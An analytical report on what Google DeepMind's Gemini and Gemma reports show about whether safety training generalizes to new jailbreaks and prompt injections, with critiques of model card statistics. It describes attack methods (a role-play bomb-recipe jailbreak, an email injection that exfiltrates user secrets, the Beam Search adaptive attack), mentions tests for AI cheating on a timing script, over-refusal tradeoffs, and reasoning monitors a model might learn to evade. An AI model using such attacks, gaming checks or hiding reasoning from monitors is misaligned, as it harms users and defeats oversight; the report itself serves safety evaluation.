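# What Google DeepMind's Gemini and Gemma reports show about safety training and new attacks

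## What it would take to show that safety training covers new attacks

Gemini and Gemma are two families of large language models, programs trained on large collections of text and other data to reply to prompts. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, builds both. Gemini runs on Google's computers, and people use it through the Gemini app, Google Search and other products, or through an interface for software developers. Google usually adds filters that can block a request or an answer. Gemma models are smaller, and anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for free. The smallest versions run offline on phones and hobbyist computers, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page, so a model's training is its only protection unless the person running it adds a filter.

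Google trains its Gemini and Gemma models to refuse requests for material such as child sexual abuse content, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and instructions for real-world harm. It has also trained recent Gemini models to ignore malicious instructions in emails or web pages. It is an open question how far the models also behave safely on kinds of request or attack that were absent from safety training. The rest of this report calls such behaviour safety generalization.

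### Training, attacks and how testers score them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. A typical example pairs a request for pipe-bomb instructions with a short, polite refusal, and the model learns to answer similar requests the same way.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own answers instead of on examples to copy. The model writes several answers to the pipe-bomb request, a scoring system rates the refusal above the recipe, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report for that model family, calls its version RL\*F, reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. The scores come from a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers and from a "critic", a model that grades answers against a written rubric.

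A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its safety policy forbids. For example, a user who expects a refusal might ask for a story in which a retired bomb-maker explains to his grandson how to make a bomb.

In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. Google tests for this with an assistant that can read and send email. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the model to forward the user's private details to the attacker's address. The model reads the email when the user asks for a summary of the latest mail, and the attack succeeds if the model sends the details.

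The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack achieves its stated goal. If the hostile email extracts the secret in 30 of 100 simulated conversations, the ASR is 30%. If an attack works one time in ten and the attacker makes ten independent attempts in each scenario, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The ASR is then 10% per attempt but about 65% per scenario, so two published figures are comparable only if the testers counted the same thing. Google's content-safety tests often use the policy violation rate instead, which is the share of responses that a judge marks as breaking the content policy. Measuring it does not require an attacker.

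### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a model with an ASR of 80%. The developer trains it to refuse a few kinds of attack, such as role-play stories and requests in scrambled spelling, then measures the ASR again. The ASR drops from 80% to 20% on fresh attacks of those kinds, but only from 80% to 70% on kinds that were absent from training, such as requests rewritten as legal riddles.

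The developer could truthfully report that safety training made the model more robust. Training lowered the success rate of familiar attacks by 60 percentage points and that of the new attacks, which use riddles, by 10, so about a sixth of the benefit carried over. Anyone who wants to break the model will use riddles instead of the familiar attacks.

Averages can hide this. If nine-tenths of the test set consists of familiar attacks, the overall ASR after training is 25%, and a reader can't recover the 70% rate on new attacks from that figure. In a report on proprietary models, Cisco proposes that developers publish ASR by family of attack strategy with every release. That would help a good deal if developers also disclosed which families were in the training data.

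### Four tests, from weak to strong

The easiest test to pass uses new prompts of a familiar kind. For example, if a model has learned to refuse role-play requests for bomb recipes, the testers write a hundred new role-play requests. A low ASR rules out plain memorisation. Google's assurance evaluations, which are internal pre-release tests run by a group outside the model's development team, meet at least this standard, because Google keeps the individual prompt sets from the developers to prevent overfitting. But Google is holding out prompts, and a held-out prompt can still use a trick that appears a thousand times in the training data. A low ASR on held-out prompts is therefore not, by itself, evidence about new attack methods.

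Changing the topic or the language is a harder test. A model trained to refuse English questions about explosives may or may not refuse questions about poisons, or questions in Swahili. If it does, its refusals probably depend on something like harmfulness rather than on a set of English words. Outsiders have trouble running this test properly because they seldom know what the training data contained. Google says that when it collects prompts for safety training, it strives to cover all its safety policies across common uses, which is sensible engineering but leaves few topics that an outside tester could confidently call new.

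New attack methods come closest to what people usually mean by a new jailbreak. The harmful goal stays the same, but the disguise is one that the training did not include. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* by taking harmful tasks from AILuminate, a set of test prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and rewriting them in styles borrowed from the humanities while preserving the intent. Because the intent is the same, a difference in success rate between the plain and rewritten prompts measures the effect of the disguise. A model that refuses both has shown some generalization, at least to the methods tried.

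An attack method that is new to one Gemini model, however, may not be new to the next. Google uses automated red teaming (ART), in which models search for inputs that make the target model fail, and adds the failures it finds to later training data. Developers can also read published jailbreaks. The clearest example of a new method is therefore one first described after the tested model finished training.

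All of this testing can use static attacks, which the attacker does not change in response to the defence. Real attackers notice what fails and try something else. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the attack against the defended model itself. Google describes a simple, mechanical example called Beam Search. It starts with a blunt instruction to email the user's secrets to the attacker. If the model does not comply, the program adds random fragments of text to the end of the instruction and measures whether the probability of success has gone up. It keeps the fragments that help, discards the rest, and repeats until the attack works.

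A model can do well against static attacks simply because they were tuned on a different model, so it is useful to know how well attacks transfer between models. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* evolves attacks against one Gemma generation and tries them on later ones. Even if an old attack fails on a new model, a fresh search against that model might find one that works.

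A successful adaptive attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but a failed one shows only that the attacker did not find one with the method, computing time and access they had. Access makes a large difference. Beam Search, for example, requires the probabilities inside the model, which someone with downloaded Gemma weights can see and an ordinary Gemini user generally cannot.

An attack can be adaptive without being new. If a developer trains a model on injections that Beam Search produced, then runs Beam Search again on the trained model, the attack adapts and every prompt is new, but the method is the same one used in training. The most informative experiment would have an attacker adapt to the trained model using a method that the training never included. It would also test harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero on all four tests but is useless.

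### The same base model, and the filters off

Suppose a model does resist unfamiliar attacks. Something caused that, and it need not have been the safety training.

Attributing a lower ASR to a training method requires comparing the same base model with and without it. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a poor substitute, because developers change many things between versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) model card describes that model as based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, with algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning and support for a new kind of video understanding. If the ASR fell from 80% to 70% between two such versions, better reasoning might account for the whole drop, because a more capable model may be better at recognizing a disguised attack. Greater ability can also raise the ASR, because the model may be better at following the attacker's complicated instructions.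 A weak model sometimes resists an attack only because it cannot carry out those instructions, which is how Google explains some of the lower ASRs of its small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

Google releases both a pre-trained and an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, but comparing them would not isolate the effect of safety training. Instruction tuning also teaches the model to hold a conversation and, in Gemma 4, adds a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A proper control would put two copies of one base model through the same instruction tuning but leave the safety examples out for one of them, which only Google can do for Gemini.

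Resistance to an attack can be credited to the model itself only if the model was tested with external safeguards off. These safeguards are the filters, classifiers and monitors that run around a model and are not part of its trained behaviour. Commercial systems normally combine them with safety training. For Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates software on a user's behalf, the AI Agent Index lists training to recognise high-stakes actions and, separately, monitoring and filtering while the model runs.

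If the invented model from earlier had a filter that stopped nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, its ASR on new attacks would fall from 70% to 7%. The untrained model behind the same filter would have an ASR of 8%. Users of the product should care about the 7%, but nearly all of that protection comes from the filter and disappears when someone runs the model without one.

Google's documents differ on this point. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) clearly meets the requirement because all safety testing was done without filters. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training and safeguards at the time of use under separate headings, so readers can at least find each one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and product-level filtering together as mitigations.

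### Where Google publishes its evidence

Technical reports are the most detailed documents for most Gemini generations. Google compares them to academic papers, and in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) it promised one for each model family. The Gemini 2.5 report covers training, automated red teaming and prompt injection. An experiment on whether safety training generalizes to new attacks would normally belong in such a report.

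Model cards briefly summarize a model's limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and Google revises them after publication. Their safety scores can be hard to use because Google may give only the change from an older model. For example, the card for Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer on reasoning, gives its content-safety results as percentage differences from Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the underlying violation rates.

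Frontier Safety Framework reports have a narrower purpose. The framework is Google DeepMind's policy on severe harms, released in May 2024 and updated in February 2025. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without added protections. The framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, assesses whether the model could give real help to someone planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Such an assessment measures what a model can do, so a finding that it falls short of a critical level is no evidence that its refusals would survive a new jailbreak.

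The safety and security report for Gemini 4 Argon brings much of this together in one document, with chapters on mitigations, dangerous capabilities, loss of control and how well the model's misuse safeguards resist jailbreaks. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi counted 217 pages in the report and 14 in the model card.

Google DeepMind does not always publish a model's documentation when it releases the model, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics faulted Google for this delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dates also matter because a result missing from one document may appear in a later one. Most of the card dates below come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, which lists the latest version of each card, so they can be months later than the model's release. The launch dates for Gemma 4 and Argon come from SiliconANGLE's *Google's new Gemma 4 models bring complex reasoning skills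 to low-power devices* (2026) and The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

| Model | Document or event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | Launch | December 2023 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Technical report | 2024 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Model card | 15 April 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preview model card | 16 April 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 family | Technical report | 17 June 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Model card | 1 August 2025 |
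| Gemini 3 Pro | Model card; Frontier Safety Framework report | November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model card | 19 February 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Model card | 19 May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Model card | 2 September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Launch | 30 September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Safety and security report | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Model card | 13 October 2026 |
| Gemma 1 | Technical report | 2024 |
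| Gemma 2 | Technical report | 2024 |
| Gemma 3 | Technical report | March 2025 |
| Gemma 4 | Launch | 2 April 2026 |
| Gemma 4 | Technical report | July 2026 |

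## How Google says it trains Gemini to be safe

Section 5.3 of the Gemini 2.5 technical report describes Gemini's safety training in about a page. It starts with automated tests, which Google builds from its content policies and two rules about helpfulness. Developers use the scores to guide each new version of the model. Under the helpfulness rules, the model should refuse only when no acceptable answer would meet the user's goal, and it should refuse respectfully, without assuming that the user means harm.

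These aims conflict. Google says the Gemini 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused a wide variety of harmless requests, so it trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse less. A difference in refusal rates between two versions may therefore partly reflect a change in what Google wanted.

### Pre-training

Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Google removes some documents beforehand to enforce its strictest policies. For Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, the filtered material includes pornography, violence and anything that breaks the law on child sexual abuse material (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, 2025).

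Filtering only removes examples from the training data, so it produces no training signal. In principle it could still work against every jailbreak, including future ones, because no prompt can extract something the model never learned. But filtering out much chemistry or medicine would make the model useless to chemists and nurses. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced detailed technical knowledge about biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, so filtering had clearly left much for later training to address.

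Google also lists "conditional pre-training" but doesn't explain it. Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually means labelling the training text, for example as toxic or acceptable. The model still trains by predicting the next word, but it learns to write differently depending on the label. The developer then gives the model the "acceptable" label when running it. Google's version may or may not work this way.

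Since Gemini 2.0, Google has also measured how easily the model can be steered towards different viewpoints and values. These measurements don't change the model, but Google says they help with alignment later on.

### Turning bad answers into examples

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Google needs prompts that Gemini handles badly. It finds some by using existing models and tools to probe Gemini for weaknesses, and people find others by talking to Gemini. Developers look for answers that break a policy and for refusals where a helpful, acceptable answer was possible. They then correct these responses with a mix of human revision and automated recipes that Google describes as "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI".

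Constitutional AI is a method from the AI company Anthropic. A model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten answer goes into the training data. If Gemini's story about the retired bomb-maker and his grandson contains a working bomb recipe, the revision might keep the grandfather and drop the recipe. In the 2.5 report, Google doesn't give its principles or say how much of the revising people do.

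The revised answer then supplies the training signal, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the revised answer, standard SFT adjusts the model's weights to make this sum smaller:

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token, given everything before it. A token assigned a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the sum, and one assigned 90% adds 0.1.

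The SFT objective doesn't include the reason the revised answer is better. The model might learn to leave bomb recipes out of everything, or only out of stories about grandfathers. Both lessons fit the example, so a test with a different disguise is needed to show which one the model learned. Varied examples make the narrow lesson less likely, which is a reason to expect some generalization from SFT, but how much is unknown without testing.

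### Two graders

RL\*F replaces the example answer with a score, and the score comes from two graders.

Google calls one of its reward models the Data Reward Model. To train it, Google generates a representative sample of answers to a set of prompts, and people give feedback on them, often by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The model learns to predict these judgements, so it can score millions of new answers without anyone reading them. Google doesn't give the formula, but a common one sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If a is 2 points higher than b, the formula gives an 88% chance that people prefer A. If people keep choosing B, training lowers a and raises b.

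The other grader, the Critic, grades answers using its written rubric and needs no new human comparisons. If Gemini starts lecturing users, developers can add a line about lecturing to the rubric and test the change on stored answers.

For the reinforcement learning, Google collects another set of prompts. The graders reward helpfulness as well as compliance with policy, so refusing everything is a poor strategy. Google doesn't say how it weights the two graders. It runs safety tests continuously during this stage to catch anything that gets worse.

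RL\*F could plausibly carry over to new attacks better than SFT does, though it would take an experiment to find out. The model trains on its own answers, including mistakes that nobody thought to write an example about, and the Critic can grade replies to prompts that no person has seen. But the graders only grade replies to prompts that Google puts into training, and a disguise that gets past Gemini may well get past a Critic that is also a language model.

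### Coverage

When Google collects prompts for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and reinforcement learning, it aims for "coverage" of its safety policies and of the ways people use the model. With Google's six content policies and, say, ten common uses, full coverage would mean having training examples for all 60 combinations.

Jailbreaks add another dimension to the grid. With 20 known attack methods, it has 1,200 squares. Google mentions policies and uses in its stated aim, but not attack methods. Some of its adversarial prompts surely use known jailbreaks, but an outsider would need to know which ones to pick a method the prompts don't include.

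Coverage describes the training data, whereas safety generalization describes how the trained model behaves in the squares that the data left empty. A model trained on all 1,200 squares could still fail on a 21st method, which the data didn't include, and a model trained on a tenth of the squares could handle the rest. It seems wise not to rely on generalization, and working hard on coverage suggests that a developer would rather not.

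### The search for a transfer claim

In the safety chapter of the Gemini 2.5 report, Google doesn't say that its safety training transfers to unseen attacks, or that reinforcement learning transfers further than SFT. It does use the word "generalize" there, but to describe the attacker's prompt injection, which has to work across many different conversations. Google credits adversarial training with Gemini 2.5's better resistance to prompt injection, but its evidence covers three attack techniques, and it makes no claim about others.

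The Gemini 3 Pro model card, from November 2025, only lists the parts of the procedure: dataset filtering, conditional pre-training, SFT, RL\*F, "safety policies and desiderata" and product-level measures such as filters. It contains neither claim. Google DeepMind writes in the card that the model is less vulnerable to jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that they are "still an open research problem". That is hard to reconcile with a belief that the training covers any new attack.

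In its February *Progress Report* (2026), Google says that SFT and reinforcement learning together keep models within the content policies. It also reports that Gemini 3 got better at resisting prompt injections, but doesn't attribute the improvement to either method.

In the contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), "Model Training" starts on page 8 and the next section starts on page 9, so the description of training can't be much longer than the one for Gemini 2.5. thezvi summarises the section as covering dataset filtering, pre-training monitoring, post-training data, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. He calls these approaches standard and complains that Google keeps its account of mitigations vague to protect trade secrets. He mentions no claim about transfer, but his summary is short and could easily have omitted one.

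Google says it runs monitors that read Argon's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It deliberately keeps the monitors' findings out of Argon's reward, because a model trained directly against them might learn to hide its reasoning.

### Why comparing releases doesn't settle it

A more capable base model can push safety scores up or down by itself, so comparing releases doesn't isolate safety training, and it can't separate SFT from RL\*F either. Suppose the rate of unsafe answers falls from 30% to 20% between two releases, and that the base model, the training data, the SFT and the RL\*F all changed. If their effects simply add up, then:

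base + data + SFT + RL\*F = −10 points

The total change alone can't show how much each of the four factors contributed. The new base model might account for the whole ten-point drop, or it might add five points while SFT removes five and RL\*F removes ten. Both cases would produce the same published scores. The effects may also not be additive, since RL\*F may work only because SFT has already taught the model what a good refusal looks like.

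Between Gemini 1.5 and 2.5, Google changed the architecture, improved the filtering of pre-training data, put more computing power into reinforcement learning, revised its algorithms and trained the model to reason before answering. The smaller models, Flash and below, also learn by imitating a larger model's predictions, so some of their behaviour may come from the larger model. Google DeepMind says Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified version of any earlier model. Its reinforcement learning can use problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Because so much else changed, a better safety score for Gemini 3 Pro can't be attributed to its safety training, let alone to one half of it.

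Separating the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning takes an ablation study, an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes. It would need four copies of the same base model: one with neither method, one with SFT only, one with reinforcement learning only and one with both. Testing safety training as a whole would need only two copies, one with the training and one without.

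### SFT without the rest

*SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* is an informal research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside language models. It was online by June 2026. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained and gave them supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with Gemini's own data mixture. It then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through later stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

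The researchers measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts and how often it refused harmless prompts that looked harmful. In other tests, they gave the model dilemmas about AI alignment, or asked it to optimise a program without editing the script that timed it and checked whether it cheated. They also ran automated graders over responses to 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers.

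The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" results across the tests. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pre-training and SFT combined. This surprised them, and they warned that the finding may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

This result is striking given the Data Reward Model and the Critic, but it doesn't show that SFT protects against new attacks, because Google DeepMind describes no test of unfamiliar jailbreak methods. Two models that refuse the same plain requests can behave very differently when someone rewrites those requests as legal riddles. If reinforcement learning helps mainly with disguised requests, these tests might not have shown that benefit.

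Similar totals can also result from effects that cancel out. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding tasks might make a model less safe, and RL\*F might then restore the lost safety. The production model would end up about as safe as the SFT-only model, even though RL\*F had a large effect.

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post also asked how the models scored before SFT, because without those scores we can't tell how much SFT and pre-training each contributed. Another asked whether the data and settings matched those used for the production models. A third suggested that Google may be bad at reinforcement learning for safety, in which case the result is weak evidence of how well the method could work for a more skilled team.

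A developer can create SFT examples by giving a model special instructions and collecting its answers, then train another model to imitate them. If an earlier Gemini that had been through reinforcement learning wrote some of the SFT examples, the "SFT-only" models inherited some of the effects of that reinforcement learning. The experiment would then separate the two methods much less clearly than it appears to.

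### Product documents and ablation studies

Google's technical reports and model cards describe products. Google didn't write them as ablation studies, so it would be unfair to fault them for not isolating the effect of each training step. Doing that would mean post-training a frontier model several times, which takes a lot of computing power, and customers mostly want to know how the finished model behaves. Publishing details, such as a list of jailbreaks that a model has never seen, can also help attackers. In the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), Google says it withholds further details about its training data "for security reasons".

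Google may have privately tested whether the training transfers to new attacks, or never tested it, so the lack of a transfer claim is not evidence that the training fails to transfer. Security is a good reason to keep the training prompts secret, but a weaker reason to withhold a single success rate on attack methods held out of training.

Google could test whether the later training stages add protection against new attacks. Its interpretability team already has SFT-only and production versions of two recent Gemini models, and building those was the expensive part. Someone at Google could attack both versions with jailbreak methods that were not used in training either one. If the attacks succeeded less often on the production models, that would be decent evidence that the later stages help. If they succeeded equally often on both, Google would know to look for protection elsewhere.

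## Gemini's scores on Google's fixed safety tests

Most of the safety scores Google publishes for a new Gemini model come from fixed tests. Broadly, Google gives the new model and an older one the same prompts, an automated grader marks the answers that break a content policy, and Google reports how much the violation rate changed. Any attacks among the prompts are static, meaning they don't adapt to the model.

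Google DeepMind runs these tests throughout training, so a good score may partly reflect developers' efforts to improve results on these particular tests. Google keeps the prompts for its assurance evaluations from developers, but the model cards include no statement that it does the same for these tests.

### The scores

In the Gemini 2.5 technical report, Google compares its 2.0 and 2.5 models with Gemini 1.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's violations fell by 0.9% on English text and 3.5% on text in other languages compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but rose by 1.8% on prompts with images. The Gemini 3 Pro model card reports a much larger change on text, −10.4% compared with 2.5 Pro. It also reports changes of +0.2% for other languages, +3.1% for images and +3.7% for unjustified refusals, or refusals of borderline prompts that the model could have answered safely.

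The table below gives the figures for Gemini 3.7 Flash and for the models in five other Google DeepMind cards: *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). A minus sign means an improvement in every column except tone, which measures how objective and respectful the model sounds. An asterisk marks a regression that Google calls non-egregious, and "pp" means percentage points.

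| Model | Compared with | Text | Other languages | Images | Unjustified refusals | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.5 Flash | −14.3% | −7.3% | +4.6%* | – | +8.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 Flash | −12.7% | −7.8% | +5.2%* | – | +1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Flash | −8.2% | +1.1%* | +6.4%* | – | +7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5 Pro | −0.9% | −3.5% | +1.8%* | – | +18.4% |
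| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro | −10.4% | +0.2%* | +3.1%* | +3.7%* | +7.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1% | +0.1%* | −2.3% | −10.4% | +3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 Pro | +0.10%* | +0.11%* | −0.33% | −0.08% | +0.02% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9% | −2.6% | 0% | +0.8%* | +8.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 pp | −5.45 pp | 0 pp | +0.25 pp | −3.31 pp |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 pp | −0.48 pp | 0 pp | +0.84 pp | −0.47 pp |
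| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 pp | +5.4 pp | 0 pp | +1.1 pp | +0.2 pp |
| Gemini 4 Argon | none in thezvi's summary | better overall | – | – | better | better |

For the Argon card, thezvi sums up the safety, tone and refusal scores as "number is better" and quotes no figures. He also criticises the choice of baselines in Argon's separate safety report.

### What −10.4% could mean

Google DeepMind describes its scores for Gemini 3 Pro as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease". That most likely means percentage points, the unit Google explicitly uses in the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. If so, at least 10.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on the text test broke policy, because Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 10.4 points lower and can't be below zero.

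Little else can be concluded from the card's −10.4%, because it could describe very different results. It could be a fall from 12% to 1.6%, which would eliminate 87% of the violations and leave a model that seldom breaks policy on this test. It could also be a fall from 60% to 49.6%, which would eliminate 17% of them and leave a model that breaks policy about half the time.

If the figure is instead a relative change, the new rate is 0.896 times the old one, so 12% becomes 10.8% and 60% becomes 53.8%. The old rate could then have been anything above zero, rather than at least 10.4%. It is even less clear whether the changes in the Gemini 2.5 report are absolute or relative, because Google explains a downward arrow only as a reduction in "the number of policy violations". If they are relative, the −0.9% for 2.5 Pro is almost no change.

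When a violation rate rises from one model to the next, the newer model's rate must be at least as large as the increase. Violations in other languages rose by 5.4 percentage points between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, so the rate for 3.8 Flash is at least 5.4%, or about one answer in 19. That figure includes the automated grader's mistakes. The prompts are presumably also harder than what people normally type, so this doesn't mean that one in 19 ordinary conversations goes badly.

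The cards don't give the number of prompts, which makes the small changes hard to interpret. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and each model has a true violation rate of 10%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone would often produce a difference of a point or two. Giving both models the same prompts should reduce the noise somewhat. But with a test of that size, the Gemini 3.1 Pro card would show no detectable change in anything, since its largest change is 0.33 points. The 5.4-point rise for Gemini 3.8 Flash would be well outside the noise.

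Google could clear up most of this by publishing both rates instead of just the difference between them. It must have both rates to calculate the difference, and it does publish absolute rates for its automated red teaming of Gemini 2.5.

### Fewer refusals and more flagged answers

Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash can be compared directly because they have the same baseline and appear in the same set of results. 2.5 Flash, the newer model, did worse on all three safety tests. On English text, for example, 2.0 Flash cut violations by 12.7% and 2.5 Flash by 8.2%. The ranking is the same whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes.

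Google attributes much of this to its effort to reduce refusals, because it expects a model that answers more borderline requests to have more of its answers flagged. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score for helpfulness and following instructions was 13.2% lower for 2.0 Flash and 13.6% higher for 2.5 Flash. The score fell by 19.7% for 2.0 Flash-Lite, and was 14.8% higher for 2.5 Pro than for 1.5 Pro.

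Google found that the extra violations were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction, and it observed no increase outside those contexts. If a novelist asks for a speech by a 1930s demagogue, for example, refusing can't break the policy on hate speech, but writing the speech might, or the grader might wrongly decide that it did. A few more nasty speeches in novels seem acceptable if the model stops refusing harmless questions.

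This explanation works less well for some later models. Gemini 3 Pro did worse on images than 2.5 Pro and refused more borderline prompts. Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse on text safety and refusals, and 3.8 Flash did worse on safety in other languages and on refusals. If the refusal test contains only English text, these models might have become more willing to answer in other languages or about images, but the cards don't specify what the test contains. Gemini 3 Flash improved on text, images and refusals, so a developer can sometimes reduce refusals without increasing violations.

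### Gains on text and losses elsewhere

The differences between the columns are more direct evidence about whether safety training generalizes. Gemini 3 Pro gained 10.4 points on text, but its score for other languages barely moved and its image score got worse. If safety training had taught it to recognise harm in general, we might expect it to improve on all three. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite similarly improved about half as much in other languages as in English, and it did worse than Gemini 1.5 Flash on images.

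The training may have failed to carry over. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate in other languages may already have been below 1%, which would have left Gemini 3 Pro almost no room to improve. The image test also uses different prompts, which may be harder than the text ones. And Google may have included images and many languages in its safety training. If so, a bad score would show a weakness on familiar kinds of input rather than a failure to generalize.

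These results are only weak evidence, but they do show that safety can improve on text while getting worse in other languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved by 0.4 points on the first and worsened by 5.4 points on the second, so a low violation rate in English is not good evidence of a low rate in another language, such as Swahili.

### Regressions marked "non-egregious"

When the automated grader flags answers, people at Google review them for egregious or dangerous material. In every model card from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind reports that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. Through Gemini 3.5 Flash, it also labels the individual regressions "non-egregious" in the table. From 3.6 Flash onwards, it omits that label but keeps the paragraph about manual review.

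Human review is a sensible addition, because a violation rate counts a crude joke and a nerve agent recipe equally. But the cards don't define "egregious" or separate the grader's false positives from real but mild violations. A new model with 100 more flagged answers than the old one has hardly changed if 95 of them are false positives, but it has got worse if 95 are mild violations. Google's sentence would be true in both cases, even if the remaining five answers were serious violations.

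The review also covers only flagged answers, so it can find false alarms but not harmful answers that the grader missed. For jailbreaks, the missed answers are the bigger worry, because this grader, like the Critic, could miss the same harms that Gemini misses. The cards also don't describe a similar review of the improvements, so some of Gemini 3 Pro's 10.4-point gain could come from fewer false alarms.

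The summaries above the tables are more favorable than the results. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3 Pro "outperforms" 2.5 Pro on safety, though it did worse on two of the three safety tests, and the 3.1 Pro card makes the same claim based on changes that are probably noise. Google DeepMind also uses "outperforms" for Gemini 3.6 Flash, partly because of a 5.45-point improvement in other languages, but two models later it writes that performance "regressed slightly" when results on the same type of test worsened by 5.4 points.

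### Why the changes don't add up across cards

Google warns in each card against comparing results across cards, because it has revised the tests. Adding up the text safety changes in the Flash cards (−3.1, −3.9, −1.35, +1.17 and −0.4) to get a long-run trend requires that kind of comparison. The total would make Gemini 3.8 Flash about 7.6 points better than 2.5 Flash.

Adding up the changes reported in successive model cards can mislead when the test changes between them. Suppose model A breaks policy 20% of the time on the old test and model B 10%. Google then switches to harder prompts, and on the new test B breaks policy 30% of the time and its successor C 25%. The two cards report changes of −10 and −5 points, so C seems to be 15 points better than A. But if A broke policy 32% of the time on the new test, C would be only 7 points better.

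Google has good reasons for revising the tests. For Gemini 2.5, it wanted them to cover more safety problems. In the later cards, it mentions reducing false positives and false negatives, and updating the prompts to keep them balanced. A test that never changes also becomes useless once every new model passes it. But Google could preserve continuity by running one old model, say Gemini 2.5 Pro, on every new version of the test and printing its score beside the others.

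Outsiders can't tell how much the tests change each time. The warning is word for word the same in all seven cards from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.8 Flash, and the last two are only 20 days apart in Google DeepMind's index. Google evidently copies some text from card to card. In the 3.8 Flash card, for example, the table compares tone with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the footnote on how to read the tone score refers to Gemini 3 Flash. The warning may be copied too, in which case some neighbouring cards would be more comparable than Google suggests.

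### The missing jailbreak number

Google doesn't describe any of these fixed tests as a jailbreak test. In the cards, it defines the text test only as an automated evaluation "measuring safety policies", so the test might consist mostly of plain harmful requests. A model could do much better on those and still answer a jailbreak like the one about the retired bomb-maker and his grandson.

The Gemini 3 Pro card lists jailbreaks as one of the model's two main risks. The other is that its behaviour may get worse over a long conversation. Google DeepMind calls the jailbreak vulnerability "improved" but unsolved, and gives no attack success rate, so "improved" could describe a fall from 80% to 79% or from 80% to 5%. Google also doesn't identify the jailbreaks it tried, or say whether any of the methods were absent from safety training and whether the product's filters were on. The admission that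 the problem is unsolved is more informative than the claim of improvement, since a company has little reason to volunteer it unless it's true.

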